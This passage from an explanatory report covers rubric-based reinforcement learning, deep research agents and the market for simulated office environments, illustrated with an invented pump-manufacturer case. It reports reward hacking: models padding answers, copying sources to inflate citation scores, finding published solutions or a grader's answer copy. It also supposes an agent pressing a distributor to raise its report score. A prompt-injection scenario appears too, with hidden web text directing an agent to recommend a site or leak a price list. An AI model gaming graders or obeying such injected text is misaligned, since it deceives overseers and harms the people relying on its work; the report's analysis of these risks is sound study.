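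With the best of three sets of training data, this raised the average score across 15 tests by 4.7 points over the starting model. The gain over training on final answers alone was between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The same division would suit a market-entry memo, with a program checking the currency conversions and a judge assessing the argument. But it protects only the part a program can check, and the directors mostly want help with the rest.

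The other remedies change the list of criteria itself. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the list varies during training. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments, a version of this method raised the share of stories preferred to the original model's from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction test. Their own method reached 73.9%. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

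### What the list leaves out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly will miss flaws that the criteria don't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model using the stronger judge and compared its answers with the original model's. Judges given the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

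They suspect the problem comes from criteria that give credit for including something, because these favour long answers with many claims, but their evidence is only a correlation. The manufacturer's model could develop the same problem. It could learn to add sections on competitors and the cost of withdrawing, each with new figures that might be wrong.

The obvious fix for this flaw is to add criteria for accuracy and brevity, which works because somebody noticed the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues worry about flaws that nobody notices. Approval doesn't show that an answer is correct, and training for it removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch.

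If the board spots nearly all arithmetic errors but is mistaken about foreign customers in the same way as the model, training will make the memos much more convincing but only a little more accurate.

A second AI reviewer may have the same blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warned. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can make mistakes unlike human ones, which people may not think to check for. They are writing about AI safety research, where a single undetected error could be disastrous, and they accept that in most fields people eventually find their errors by trying things out. The manufacturer would also find its error this way, but only after opening the foreign subsidiary.

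This is an argument rather than an experimental result. It is weak for stories, where the annotators were unanimous in about 70% of comparisons, but much stronger for research directions. The AI safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, so they would have trouble writing a list of criteria they all accepted. A list that only some of them accepted would train the model to share those people's opinions.

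### What kind of signal a rubric gives

A rubric score doesn't fit neatly on either side of the original dispute. Training on it counts as outcome-based reinforcement learning, but the judge reads the memo before anyone acts on it, so the score contains no information about real-world results. In that respect it resembles the advance approval that Byrnes analysed.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes rubrics that grade each intermediate step. These rubrics can catch a model that reaches a good answer by bad reasoning. Training on them would be process-based, with a judge model replacing the human supervisor.

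How this kind of reward affects goal pursuit depends on how much the model does before it is scored. A model that writes one memo and stops has taken no earlier actions that could raise its score. It had no chance to gain money or influence, so it can't learn from the score that either is useful. It can still learn to flatter the judge or pad the memo, which are single-step hacks that MONA also allows.

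Suppose an agent works for a week before writing its report. It emails distributors, collects quotes and presses one distributor for a letter of support, which the judge then counts as evidence of demand. Group-relative training gives equal credit to everything the agent did in a successful attempt, so it reinforces pressing the distributor as well as writing the report. In the MONA experiments, ordinary training taught this sort of multi-step scheme and MONA prevented it. The agent would be learning to choose actions for their effects, but the rewarded effect would be a high-scoring report rather than a profitable subsidiary.

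So rubric rewards give little support to the idea that training without outcome signals produces models that don't pursue goals. They may be about as safe as approval in advance for short answers, but in long tasks they bring back the incentive that approval in advance removes, with a less reliable target.

That conclusion about long tasks is a deduction from how the training works. The experiments above mostly trained fairly small models to produce a single answer, and they measured the quality of the answers, not how the models responded to obstacles. Motwani and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work, for which they suggest training an agent in stages. It would first only gather sources, then also combine them, and finally write the report as well, with new criteria at each stage. Because the later stages would still include the earlier ones, an agent that wrote a good final report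 could still be rewarded for whatever it did while gathering its sources.

The experiments also don't show whether higher rubric scores lead to better decisions. A developer could test this on old cases by giving models only the information firms had when they decided whether to enter a market, then comparing the memos' scores with what happened later. Leaked results and small samples would be a problem here too. If the scores were unrelated to the results, more rubric training would make the memos look better without reducing the manufacturer's chance of losing its money.

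## Deep research agents as a test of open-ended training

Most of the models in the rubric experiments wrote a single answer. A *deep research agent* is a language model with search tools that plans an investigation, reads what it finds, revises its plan and writes a long report with citations, all before anyone scores its work. OpenAI, Google and other companies sell these agents for jobs such as market research, literature reviews and early due diligence. Outcome signals are scarce in this kind of work, so the agents show what developers can build by training on the quality of a report instead of on the results of following it.

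### One run on the market-entry question

Suppose the manufacturer makes irrigation pumps and asks a deep research agent whether to start selling them in a particular country (the details of this run are invented). OpenAI's agent begins with a few questions, perhaps about the budget and whether the pumps are for farms or gardens. In a February 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said her team added this step because people rarely give enough detail in their first message. Once they have answered, the manufacturer's staff can do something else while the agent works, which takes 5 to 30 minutes according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025).

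*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research agent as repeatedly choosing between four actions: think, use a tool, cite a source or give the answer. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model reads before its next choice, so each step can depend on everything it has found.

The agent looks for the size of the market and finds a trade magazine that reports growth of 9% a year. It looks up the original figure and finds that the 9% refers to a single year after a drought. It also finds a notice on a government website that imported pumps will need a new safety certificate from next spring. The request didn't mention certificates, but the agent changes its plan and looks up how long certification takes and which competitors already have it. It converts some prices with a short program. Then it writes a twelve-page report, with a link after each figure,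 and recommends selling through a distributor until the certificate arrives.

The manufacturer's staff chose the question and will choose what to do with the report, but the agent decided without their approval which sources to trust, which problems deserved more reading and when to stop. In a similar demonstration by OpenAI, the user wants statistics on phone use and interest in learning languages in various countries, along with advice on which markets to target for a new translation app.

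### How developers trained the commercial agents

OpenAI trained its deep research agent with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), these ranged from tasks with known answers to open-ended tasks with a rubric. A task with a known answer might be to find when a country last changed its tariff on pumps, while an open-ended one might be to write a report on its pump market (both examples are invented). A grader model reasoned about each response and compared it with the answer or the rubric. OpenAI reports that this training taught the agent to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack when necessary.

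The system card doesn't give the proportion of open-ended tasks. The agent was also a version of o3, which OpenAI had already trained to reason. So it is hard to tell how much of the agent's persistence came from rubrics and how much from tasks with known answers.

Many companies instead build agents by fixing a sequence of operations and using a language model to carry out some of them. Josh Tobin, who leads the product with Fulford, told Sequoia Capital that this approach produces a prototype quickly but soon fails in practice, because designers can't anticipate every situation. Fulford said that in OpenAI's agent the process is "all driven by the model itself".

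In 2022, Ought used literature reviews as its example of work that people could supervise step by step. Less than three years later, OpenAI instead trained a whole system to do such reviews and scored its final results. Tobin thought developers could now do the same for any use case with a reward they can define, which includes writing reports that are graded against a rubric.

Google has disclosed less about how it trained its agent. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, report that Google scaled up reinforcement learning for multi-step search and trained the agent to invent fewer facts and write better reports. They don't explain how Google measured report quality. In April 2026 Google moved the agent to a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added a slower version for thorough work. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, mention teaching the agent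 to use varied sources and weigh conflicting evidence, but write mostly about connections to companies' private data. OpenAI switched its own agent to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*.

### Why short questions teach too little

DR Tulu is more useful as evidence because its developers, mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, released the model, data and training code. They started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and wanted to train it directly on long reports. Most earlier open agents had learned through reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers, which a program or judge model can check easily.

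An agent answering a short question can tell when it has finished. If the question is which year a tariff changed, the agent can stop once it finds the year. The market-entry question doesn't specify which topics the report should cover or how much evidence each one needs. Training on short questions gives a model little practice at deciding these things.

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four sets of questions that require long answers. ScholarQA tests reviews of scientific literature, including their citations. HealthBench covers medical conversations, ResearchQA covers research questions from many fields, and DeepResearchBench tests general reports. People wrote or checked the scoring criteria for all four. HealthBench scores can be negative because some criteria deduct points for harmful advice.

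| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
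| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

(The paper prints 53.9 as the average after imitation, but the four scores average 54.5.)

Search-R1, which was trained on short questions, did worse than Qwen3-8B did before any of this training. The comparison is rough because the two started from different models and Search-R1 doesn't provide citations. Tongyi DeepResearch was also trained mainly on short questions and did much better, though it is nearly four times the size of DR Tulu.

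Shao and colleagues' own imitation data, which mixed long and short questions, allow a cleaner comparison. Removing the long questions substantially lowered scores on long reports. Removing the short ones hurt performance on short questions but made little difference to long reports. Reinforcement learning on long questions alone then raised the model's average on three sets of short questions from 58.0 to 61.3. The ability carried over from long questions to short ones, but not reliably in the other direction. For long reports, training on the open-ended task itself worked better than relying on transfer from easier tasks, one option Bowkis and colleagues raised.

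### Criteria that change with the model

To train on long reports, Shao and colleagues needed criteria for thousands of questions. A model can write the criteria for each question, but if it does so before anyone has done the research, it has no information about what the research should uncover. Its criteria for the pump report might cover tariffs and competitors but omit the new certificate.

Their method starts with a web search on each question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes initial criteria, which remain in use throughout training. At every step, the model being trained investigates the same question several times, and GPT-4.1 compares the attempts and writes further criteria. If only one attempt found the certificate rule, a new criterion could give credit for discussing certification. Other new criteria deduct points for bad habits. For example, some attempts may copy passages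 from their sources word for word so that the citations match perfectly, and a negative criterion can remove the advantage of copying.

The list would soon become very long, so a program prunes it. It discards any added criterion on which all the attempts got the same score, then keeps those on which the scores differ most. This suits group-relative training, but the criteria it keeps may not be the most important. If every attempt makes the same mistake about foreign customers, a new criterion that catches the mistake will give them all the same score, and the program will discard it.

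Changing the criteria brought modest gains. The full method scored up to two points higher on average than training on the initial criteria alone, and its lead grew as training continued. In a shorter experiment of 500 steps, Shao and colleagues compared different fixed lists of criteria. The model's average score rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on a web search, to 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote without searching, and to 54.8 with one general instruction for all questions. This experiment used only scientific questions for training, and nearly all the improvement was on ScholarQA. Even with the best list, none of the other three scores rose by as much as half a point.

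Grading didn't require a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, both wrote the criteria and did the judging, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models. A weak model can do this partly because it has the advantage of comparing several finished attempts, whereas the model in training sees only its own. But Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward didn't always mean a higher benchmark score, so even criteria that changed during training were an imperfect guide.

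### What imitation contributed first

Before reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues trained the model to reproduce about 16,000 recordings of GPT-5 doing research. They kept only recordings in the right format. For short questions, they also required the right answer, a check that was impossible for the long questions.

Imitation raised the average by 22.6 points, about two thirds of the total gain, and reinforcement learning added another 11.1. Imitation also took far less compute, at 136 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) compared with 27,000 for the final reinforcement learning run. These figures exclude the compute used to train GPT-5, which supplied the behaviour to imitate.

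Imitating only 5% of the recordings improved long-report scores substantially, and using more than half of them added little. Reinforcement learning without any imitation also improved the model greatly, but it didn't catch up with a run that had started from that 5%. Imitation mostly got the model to a useful starting point quickly, and the rubric rewards then improved it beyond what imitation could achieve.

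Both stages are evidence against the idea that developers without outcome signals can only build systems that wait for instructions. Training rewarded the model for finished reports that scored well on a rubric, and the model learned how to investigate as a result. It also learned to vary its tools by benchmark, using the search engine for scientific papers 90% of the time on ScholarQA, and web search and browsing for about 55% of its tool calls on DeepResearchBench.

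DR Tulu's average score across four benchmarks was 15.6 points higher than that of Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open agent, and 0.7 points higher than that of OpenAI Deep Research. Its lead over OpenAI's agent comes entirely from ScholarQA, where citations count toward the score. OpenAI's agent scored higher on the other three benchmarks, though its HealthBench and ResearchQA scores come from samples of only 100 questions. GPT-5 with search had a slightly higher average than both agents. DR Tulu and OpenAI's agent differed far more in cost than in quality. A ScholarQA question cost about a fifth of a cent with DR Tulu and $1.80 with OpenAI's agent.

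Agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps still did well in their own specialty. Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs Claude Sonnet through a sequence designed for scientific reviews, scored 87.7 on the ScholarQA test, almost level with DR Tulu, but only 36.1 on general reports. Designers who know in advance what the work will involve can therefore use steps that people understand, as Ought prefers, with little loss of performance, but the manufacturer's question is harder to plan for.

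DR Tulu did less well on a test closer to professional practice. Medical experts helped write 47 questions about rare genetic diseases and whether particular treatments might work. The systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the facts the experts wanted, but DR Tulu remained competitive in how well it supported its claims.

### Building the question from the evidence

DR Tulu's developers started with a question and worked out what a good answer should contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *DEEPRUBRIC*, starting with documents and writing a question whose answer those documents supported.

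For the pump market, their method would start with a broad topic such as irrigation in the region. A model would divide the topic into narrower questions, perhaps about import rules, local competitors and water use, and search for documents on each. It would divide these questions again, to a depth of three levels, and drop any without supporting documents. The result would be a tree of questions, each with its evidence attached. One of the narrowest might be when the certificate rule takes effect, supported by the government notice.

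A model then works back from the outermost questions to write one research request and a list of criteria, seven on average. About 58% of the criteria check facts against particular documents, and the rest concern comparison or reasoning. A second model, GPT-5.1, reviews each pair of request and criteria. It rejected 7.9% of all candidates and revised 91.5% of the rest, leaving about 9,000 pairs for training.

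Zhu and colleagues trained the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, with these pairs. It averaged 68.3 on ScholarQA, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, while DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after about 9,700. These hours aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different processors and Zhu and colleagues searched stored documents during training, which is faster than searching the live web. But their method also needed fewer practice attempts, about 72,000 compared with 486,000. They put their whole training budget at $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu.

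The comparison uses an intermediate version of DR Tulu. After its full 27,000 hours, DR Tulu averaged 69.8 on the same three tests. Zhu and colleagues' method still offers large savings, but it fell slightly short of that result, reaching 69.4 after they doubled their data and trained for longer.

Zhu and colleagues also kept the questions fixed and changed only how a model wrote the criteria. After 75 training steps, criteria from the evidence tree gave an average of 67.1, compared with 64.8 for criteria written from the question alone and 63.3 for criteria written from the question and search results. Shao and colleagues, however, had found that adding search results helped. The differences are small in both experiments, so it isn't clear that a single search improves the criteria.

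The tree makes open-ended work easier to grade partly because it includes only questions with supporting documents, so somebody has already written down something close to an answer. A tree could include the date of the certificate rule, but not whether farmers will buy this manufacturer's pumps, because no document contains the answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their sources, Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, may not suit legal, clinical or private company research. This training should make an agent better at gathering what is known, but it gives less practice at judging what to do when no document has the answer.

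### Errors that readers can and cannot find

Citations help a reader check a report only if they support the claims next to them. ScholarQA uses two scores to assess this. Citation precision measures how far the cited sources support the statements that cite them, and citation recall measures how many of the statements that need support have it. Zhu and colleagues list both scores for several systems.

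| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu (9,700 hours) | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DeepRubric (750 hours) | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4 | 81.2 |

All four commercial systems scored below 50 for recall, so a manufacturer that checked their reports would find many statements without adequate support. The figures come from academics with competing systems, and the companies have since released newer models. The test may also favour DR Tulu, which cites the exact passage it relies on, whereas commercial systems usually link to a whole page. Even so, DR Tulu started from a model that scored 53.7 and 40.3, so developers can improve citations a great deal by training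 for them.

At the launch, OpenAI also acknowledged that its agent sometimes invented facts, could confuse rumours with authoritative sources and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. OpenAI's safety tests included questions about social groups, some of which didn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown". The agent was right 95% of the time when there was a clear answer, but only 63% of the time on the ambiguous questions, because it was reluctant to choose "unknown". This habit makes an adviser risky for a firm deciding whether to go abroad, since there may be no way to know the answer.

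Later models make fewer errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that responses containing an error were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, on a sample of ChatGPT queries with search enabled. Other models checked the responses, and OpenAI warns that these checkers may make mistakes too.

Omissions are harder to detect. Willison (2025), who had got some great results from OpenAI's agent, pointed out that references let a reader catch most invented facts but don't reveal crucial details that the searches didn't find. If the agent had missed the certificate rule, every citation in the pump report could have been accurate and the manufacturer might still have shipped pumps it couldn't sell.

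Rubric graders can also miss factual errors. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong date or name. A judge model then scored both versions. The true report failed to score higher in 99 cases (13.2%) when the criteria were written from the question and a web search, and in 46 cases (6.1%) when they came from an evidence tree. A list of about seven criteria leaves much of a long report unchecked, and false statements in those parts don't lower the score.

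### Agent, tool or both

The manufacturer delegates the research and keeps the decision. The agent has considerable operational autonomy for half an hour, but the product is still tool-like because it only delivers a report. However, by choosing what to read, the agent also influences the directors' decision, since they can't consider a certificate they never hear about.

It is less clear whether the agent pursues goals. It changes its searches when they fail, and training rewards it for reports that score well. Shao and colleagues scored DR Tulu's finished reports, so it still had an incentive to raise the score by whatever means worked. Approval in advance would remove that incentive. They found that it copied sources to improve citations, which is fairly harmless, partly because the agent can only search and read.

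OpenAI restricted what its agent could do for security reasons unrelated to outcome signals. Web pages can contain instructions meant for an AI system. A distributor could hide text on its site instructing the agent to recommend it, or to send the manufacturer's price list to a particular web address. Before OpenAI added protections, attempts to make the agent recommend a website succeeded in about 3% of text-only tests, and afterwards none did. OpenAI also prevented the agent from leaking private data through web addresses it constructed itself, and kept its programming tool off the internet.

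When OpenAI launched deep research, it already sold a separate product, Operator, that could take actions on websites, and it said it wanted to combine the two. In July 2025 it offered deep research with a visual browser inside a broader product called ChatGPT agent, and kept the report-only version as an option. OpenAI may have trained the model further for this, but the dates suggest that the original agent produced only reports largely because OpenAI had built it as a research product, and less because its training could produce nothing else.

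Google's limits also look like product choices. Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists only text and images as outputs. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a setting that lets developers approve the research plan before the agent begins. Without it, the agent starts immediately. Since February 2026, users of OpenAI's agent have been able to interrupt and redirect a run. Both companies let people supervise the steps but don't require it.

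The agents' training helps explain why a careful firm would still want a person to make the decision. The rubrics reward coverage, evidence and sound comparison, and none of the published training methods used information on how decisions turned out. A firm might reasonably let the agent do all the reading but ignore its advice about going abroad.

Some firms may let software act on a report before a person reads it. Haas and Tadepalli describe Google's reports both as morning reading for analysts and as a first step in longer automated processes. The manufacturer could pass the pump report to another program that picks three distributors and writes to them overnight. The research agent would need no new training for this, and its recommendation would take effect before any director had read it.

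## What developers pay for: simulated white-collar workplaces

A deep research agent only searches, reads and writes. If the pump manufacturer also wants an AI system to change customer records, pay invoices or place orders, the model needs somewhere to practise where mistakes do no harm. AI developers now buy simulated offices for this. Their purchases are evidence of what they expect models to learn, since few firms would pay for thousands of practice tasks they thought useless. But developers can be wrong about what training will achieve, and the sellers' descriptions of their products are advertising.

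### One customer record, many attempts

Suppose a distributor emails the manufacturer to say that it has moved to a new warehouse, that a different person now handles purchasing, and that the pumps already on order should go to the new address (an invented example). A clerk would find the distributor in the customer database, change the address and the contact, and correct the open order. To train a model to do this, a developer needs:

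- a working copy of the database software, with the same forms and buttons
- a starting state, such as 400 invented customers, two of them with nearly the same name, and an inbox containing the distributor's email
- a task, which can be as short as "Deal with this morning's email from the distributor"
- a grader, here a program that inspects the database afterwards
- a way to restore the starting state so that the model can try again

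Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They treat the software and its data as the environment, and the instruction and its grader as the task. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks. Turing, a company that sells such environments, describes the same parts in *Structure the next generation of model reasoning*. The company's packages include commands for fetching a task, resetting the environment and scoring the result.

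After each attempt, the grader checks that the right record has the new address and contact, that the open order has changed too, and that every other record is unchanged. Without the check on other records, a model could pass by changing the records of both distributors with similar names, and training would reinforce that behavior. Updating a record meets all three of Karpathy's conditions for such training, unlike deciding whether to enter a foreign market.

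Sellers can make the exercise harder by connecting several copied applications. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes combining a messaging program, a browser and a code editor, so that a request for a change can arrive by message halfway through. In the manufacturer's case, the distributor might write again to say that half the pumps should still go to the old warehouse. Turing's *AGI Advance* (2026) advertises a sales environment that covers four business platforms and checks individual steps as well as the result.

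A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many people generate website copies that are too buggy to be useful for training. For example, if a copied database loses an address whenever the user presses Enter, a model trained on it will learn to avoid pressing Enter.

Some graders look at how the model reached the result. Plato, which copies jobs in fields such as customer support, accounting and healthcare administration, says it also checks whether the agent followed the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). The manufacturer might require staff to phone a customer before changing a delivery address, because fraudsters send emails like this one. A model that updated the record perfectly but skipped the call would lose credit. But if the model gets that score only after the whole attempt, it doesn't provide the protection of MONA's approval in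 advance.

### Tasks that a model sometimes passes

Group-relative training needs attempts with different scores, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that passes 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 128. One person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since practice on the easier tasks can help the model learn to do the ones it always fails. The developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

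If a model never passes a task, the task may be too hard or the grader may be broken. In *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, Pareto AI, which supplies training data, complains that its tools do not help people tell which, and that the cause is sometimes as trivial as a misnamed folder. One remedy from the interviews is to have a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer. Pareto says that about 70% of the tasks in one data science project needed adjusting before models passed them at a useful rate, and that an expert may spend 30 to 40 hours developing a single task.

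This requirement makes fuzzy work hard to include. Before anyone can say that a model gave the manufacturer good strategic advice in 5% of its attempts, someone has to decide what counts as good advice, and the directors may not agree.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking as their main concern about quality. In programming tasks, models have searched for a published solution, or looked in the project's history for a later version with the bug already fixed. A model in the simulated office might similarly find the grader's copy of the finished database. One founder said preventing such tricks takes many rounds of checking, and the problem remained a priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. People can recognise these tricks once they look, but when a model's strategy memo gets a high score, reviewers may be unable to tell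 whether the strategy is good or the model exploited a weakness in the rubric.

### What a simulated office costs

The prices below date from around the start of 2026. The figure for a website comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the rest from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack | up to about $300,000 |
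| One task | mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex programming task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

A developer that bought one $300,000 copy and 300 tasks at $1,000 each would pay $600,000, or $2,000 per task. Training on them would cost even more, about $720,000, based on an estimate by Mechanize, another seller, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task. A developer that saved a few hundred dollars by buying a badly graded task would therefore lose more than that in wasted computing.

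Demanding expert work is hard to buy at these prices. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the 30 to 40 hours that Pareto describes would cost $3,000 to $4,000 before the seller added a margin. Developers may therefore buy shorter, more routine tasks, even where an expert could write a good grader for a longer one.

The figures come from what people remembered or had heard, not from invoices. Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine others, all anonymous. Some sell environments and so have a reason to describe a booming market. Several interviewees agreed on the price of tasks, and two founders independently gave the same premium for exclusive use, but the $300,000 figure comes from one person. Sellers often don't know how a developer uses what it buys. The post gives Barber and Denain's opinions, not Epoch AI's, and they expected the situation to be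 quite different within a year.

The best-known figure is less certain than any of these. According to Barber and Denain, the news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Çelebi (2025), in *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, calls this a reported plan, but a company can discuss a sum without committing to it. Even $1 billion would be small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

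### Sellers and buyers

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Larger companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data have joined them. One of these, Surge, reported $1.2 billion in revenue for 2024, according to Çelebi, and has set up a group to build environments. Mechanize makes a small number of detailed environments, mostly for programming.

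Mercor began as a hiring platform. It now recruits doctors, lawyers, consultants and other experts to break their jobs into step-by-step tasks, according to Business Report's *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers*, a summary of a Bloomberg article. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had also bought Deeptune, a maker of simulated workplaces whose backers included Mercor's chief executive. In November, investors put $750 million into Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

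Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Contractors receive 60–70% of what the company bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which cites Bloomberg. That would leave Mercor with roughly $180 million to $250 million. Much of the revenue may come from other expert work Mercor sells, including rubrics, rather than from simulated offices.

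Environments appear to be a growing share of such work. Scale AI, an older data supplier, said in February 2026 that environments made up almost half of its new training-data projects, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The same article describes Halluminate, a nine-person firm that builds environments for finance. Its chief executive claims annualised revenue of more than $50 million and says that four of the five large American developers of closed models are customers.

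Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and they report that it has bought hundreds of copies of websites to train ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, 300 sites would cost $6 million. Google already owns the programs that others have to copy, such as Docs and Sheets. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* reports that developers teach models to use Salesforce's customer database, Zendesk's support software and Cerner's health records.

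Chinese developers are another market. Kourabi and Patel think Surge already sells to Moonshot and Z.ai. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to reach such customers.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. Firms like the pump manufacturer, which might eventually use the agents, contributed little directly. This only partly supports the view that customer demand will lead to funding for new training signals. Developers and their investors are mostly spending ahead of that demand, and they could be wrong about how much work customers will hand over.

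Programming is still most in demand, but Barber and Denain found the most growth in *enterprise workflows*, routine office tasks such as filing an expense report, building a spreadsheet table or updating customer records. Interest in mathematics may be shrinking. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that the skills don't transfer as well to other work. This weakens the hope that judgement learned on checkable problems will carry over to fuzzy ones. Developers would also have little reason to pay for simulated offices if mathematics were enough to teach a model office work.

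### What becomes of a banker's job

One founder told Barber and Denain that developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The founder thought enterprise workflows were perfect on both counts. This is one seller's impression of its customers, but it fits the tasks that other interviewees described. Much of a banker's work is valuable but hard to quantify, and such a preference would leave it out.

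Suppose the manufacturer decides to buy a local pump distributor instead of building its own sales network, and hires an investment bank to advise it. The table is an illustration, not an actual seller's list.

| Part of the work | What a grader could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Update the draft contract | Whether it follows the latest instructions | Whether the instructions were wise |
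| Value the distributor | The formulas and the sources of the figures | Whether farmers will keep buying pumps |
| Read the distributor's contracts | Whether the model finds the problems an expert planted | Problems the expert didn't think of |
| Recommend a price | Whether the memo compares similar sales | What the owner would have accepted |
| Choose when to make an offer | Whether the memo discusses timing | Whether waiting would have been cheaper |
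| Keep the client's trust | Whether messages are clear and polite | Whether the client admits what worries it |

Halluminate's tasks show how demanding checkable work can be. For a test published in August 2026, it built 88 tasks from real private equity deals, with identifying details removed. In one, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal kept changing, so the agent had to find the latest instructions. It also had to leave alone the clauses that didn't need editing. Agents missed necessary changes or relied on outdated figures. A specialist can grade this work because the correct terms are in the documents and the agent doesn't have to decide what they should be.

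Law divides in much the same way. WOWO radio's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces* summarises a report by The Atlantic on a simulated lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility. The simulation comes with more than 100 invented documents, including medical payment records and a death certificate. A grader could easily check whether a model noticed that two of them gave different dates. Whether the family should settle before trial depends partly on how a jury would react and how long the family can bear to wait, which the documents can't establish.

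The Atlantic also described Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer that Turing invented, with employee reviews, workplace disputes and office gossip. These details make the setting more like a real office, but they don't necessarily make the task fuzzy, because a model may only have to ignore the gossip while looking for somebody's salary.

An expert who writes a gradable task usually knows the answer in advance, which changes the skill the task exercises. If she hides a clause that lets the distributor's main supplier cancel when the owner changes, the model has to find it. A banker reading real contracts doesn't know whether there is anything to find. He has to judge when to stop reading, and whether a worrying clause is a reason to abandon the purchase or just to ask for a lower price.

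Pareto claims that the need for a grade often distorts the task. To take an invented example, "Should we buy this distributor?" might become "Value the distributor from its 2025 accounts at a discount rate of 11%, and list every contract that ends if the owner changes." A program could grade most of the answer to the second version, but whoever wrote that version has already made the difficult choices. Pareto's post describes dozens of projects that were supposed to test expert reasoning but really tested the ability to follow instructions.

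Pareto also estimates that about 90% of expert work depends on judgement with subjective criteria, and that even in mathematics and programming, only about 20% of an expert's routine work can be checked exactly. These are rough averages from its own projects, and Pareto wants to sell developers a solution. Training can still reach some of the 90%, since rubric rewards don't need an exact test.

### Is fuzzy work becoming checkable?

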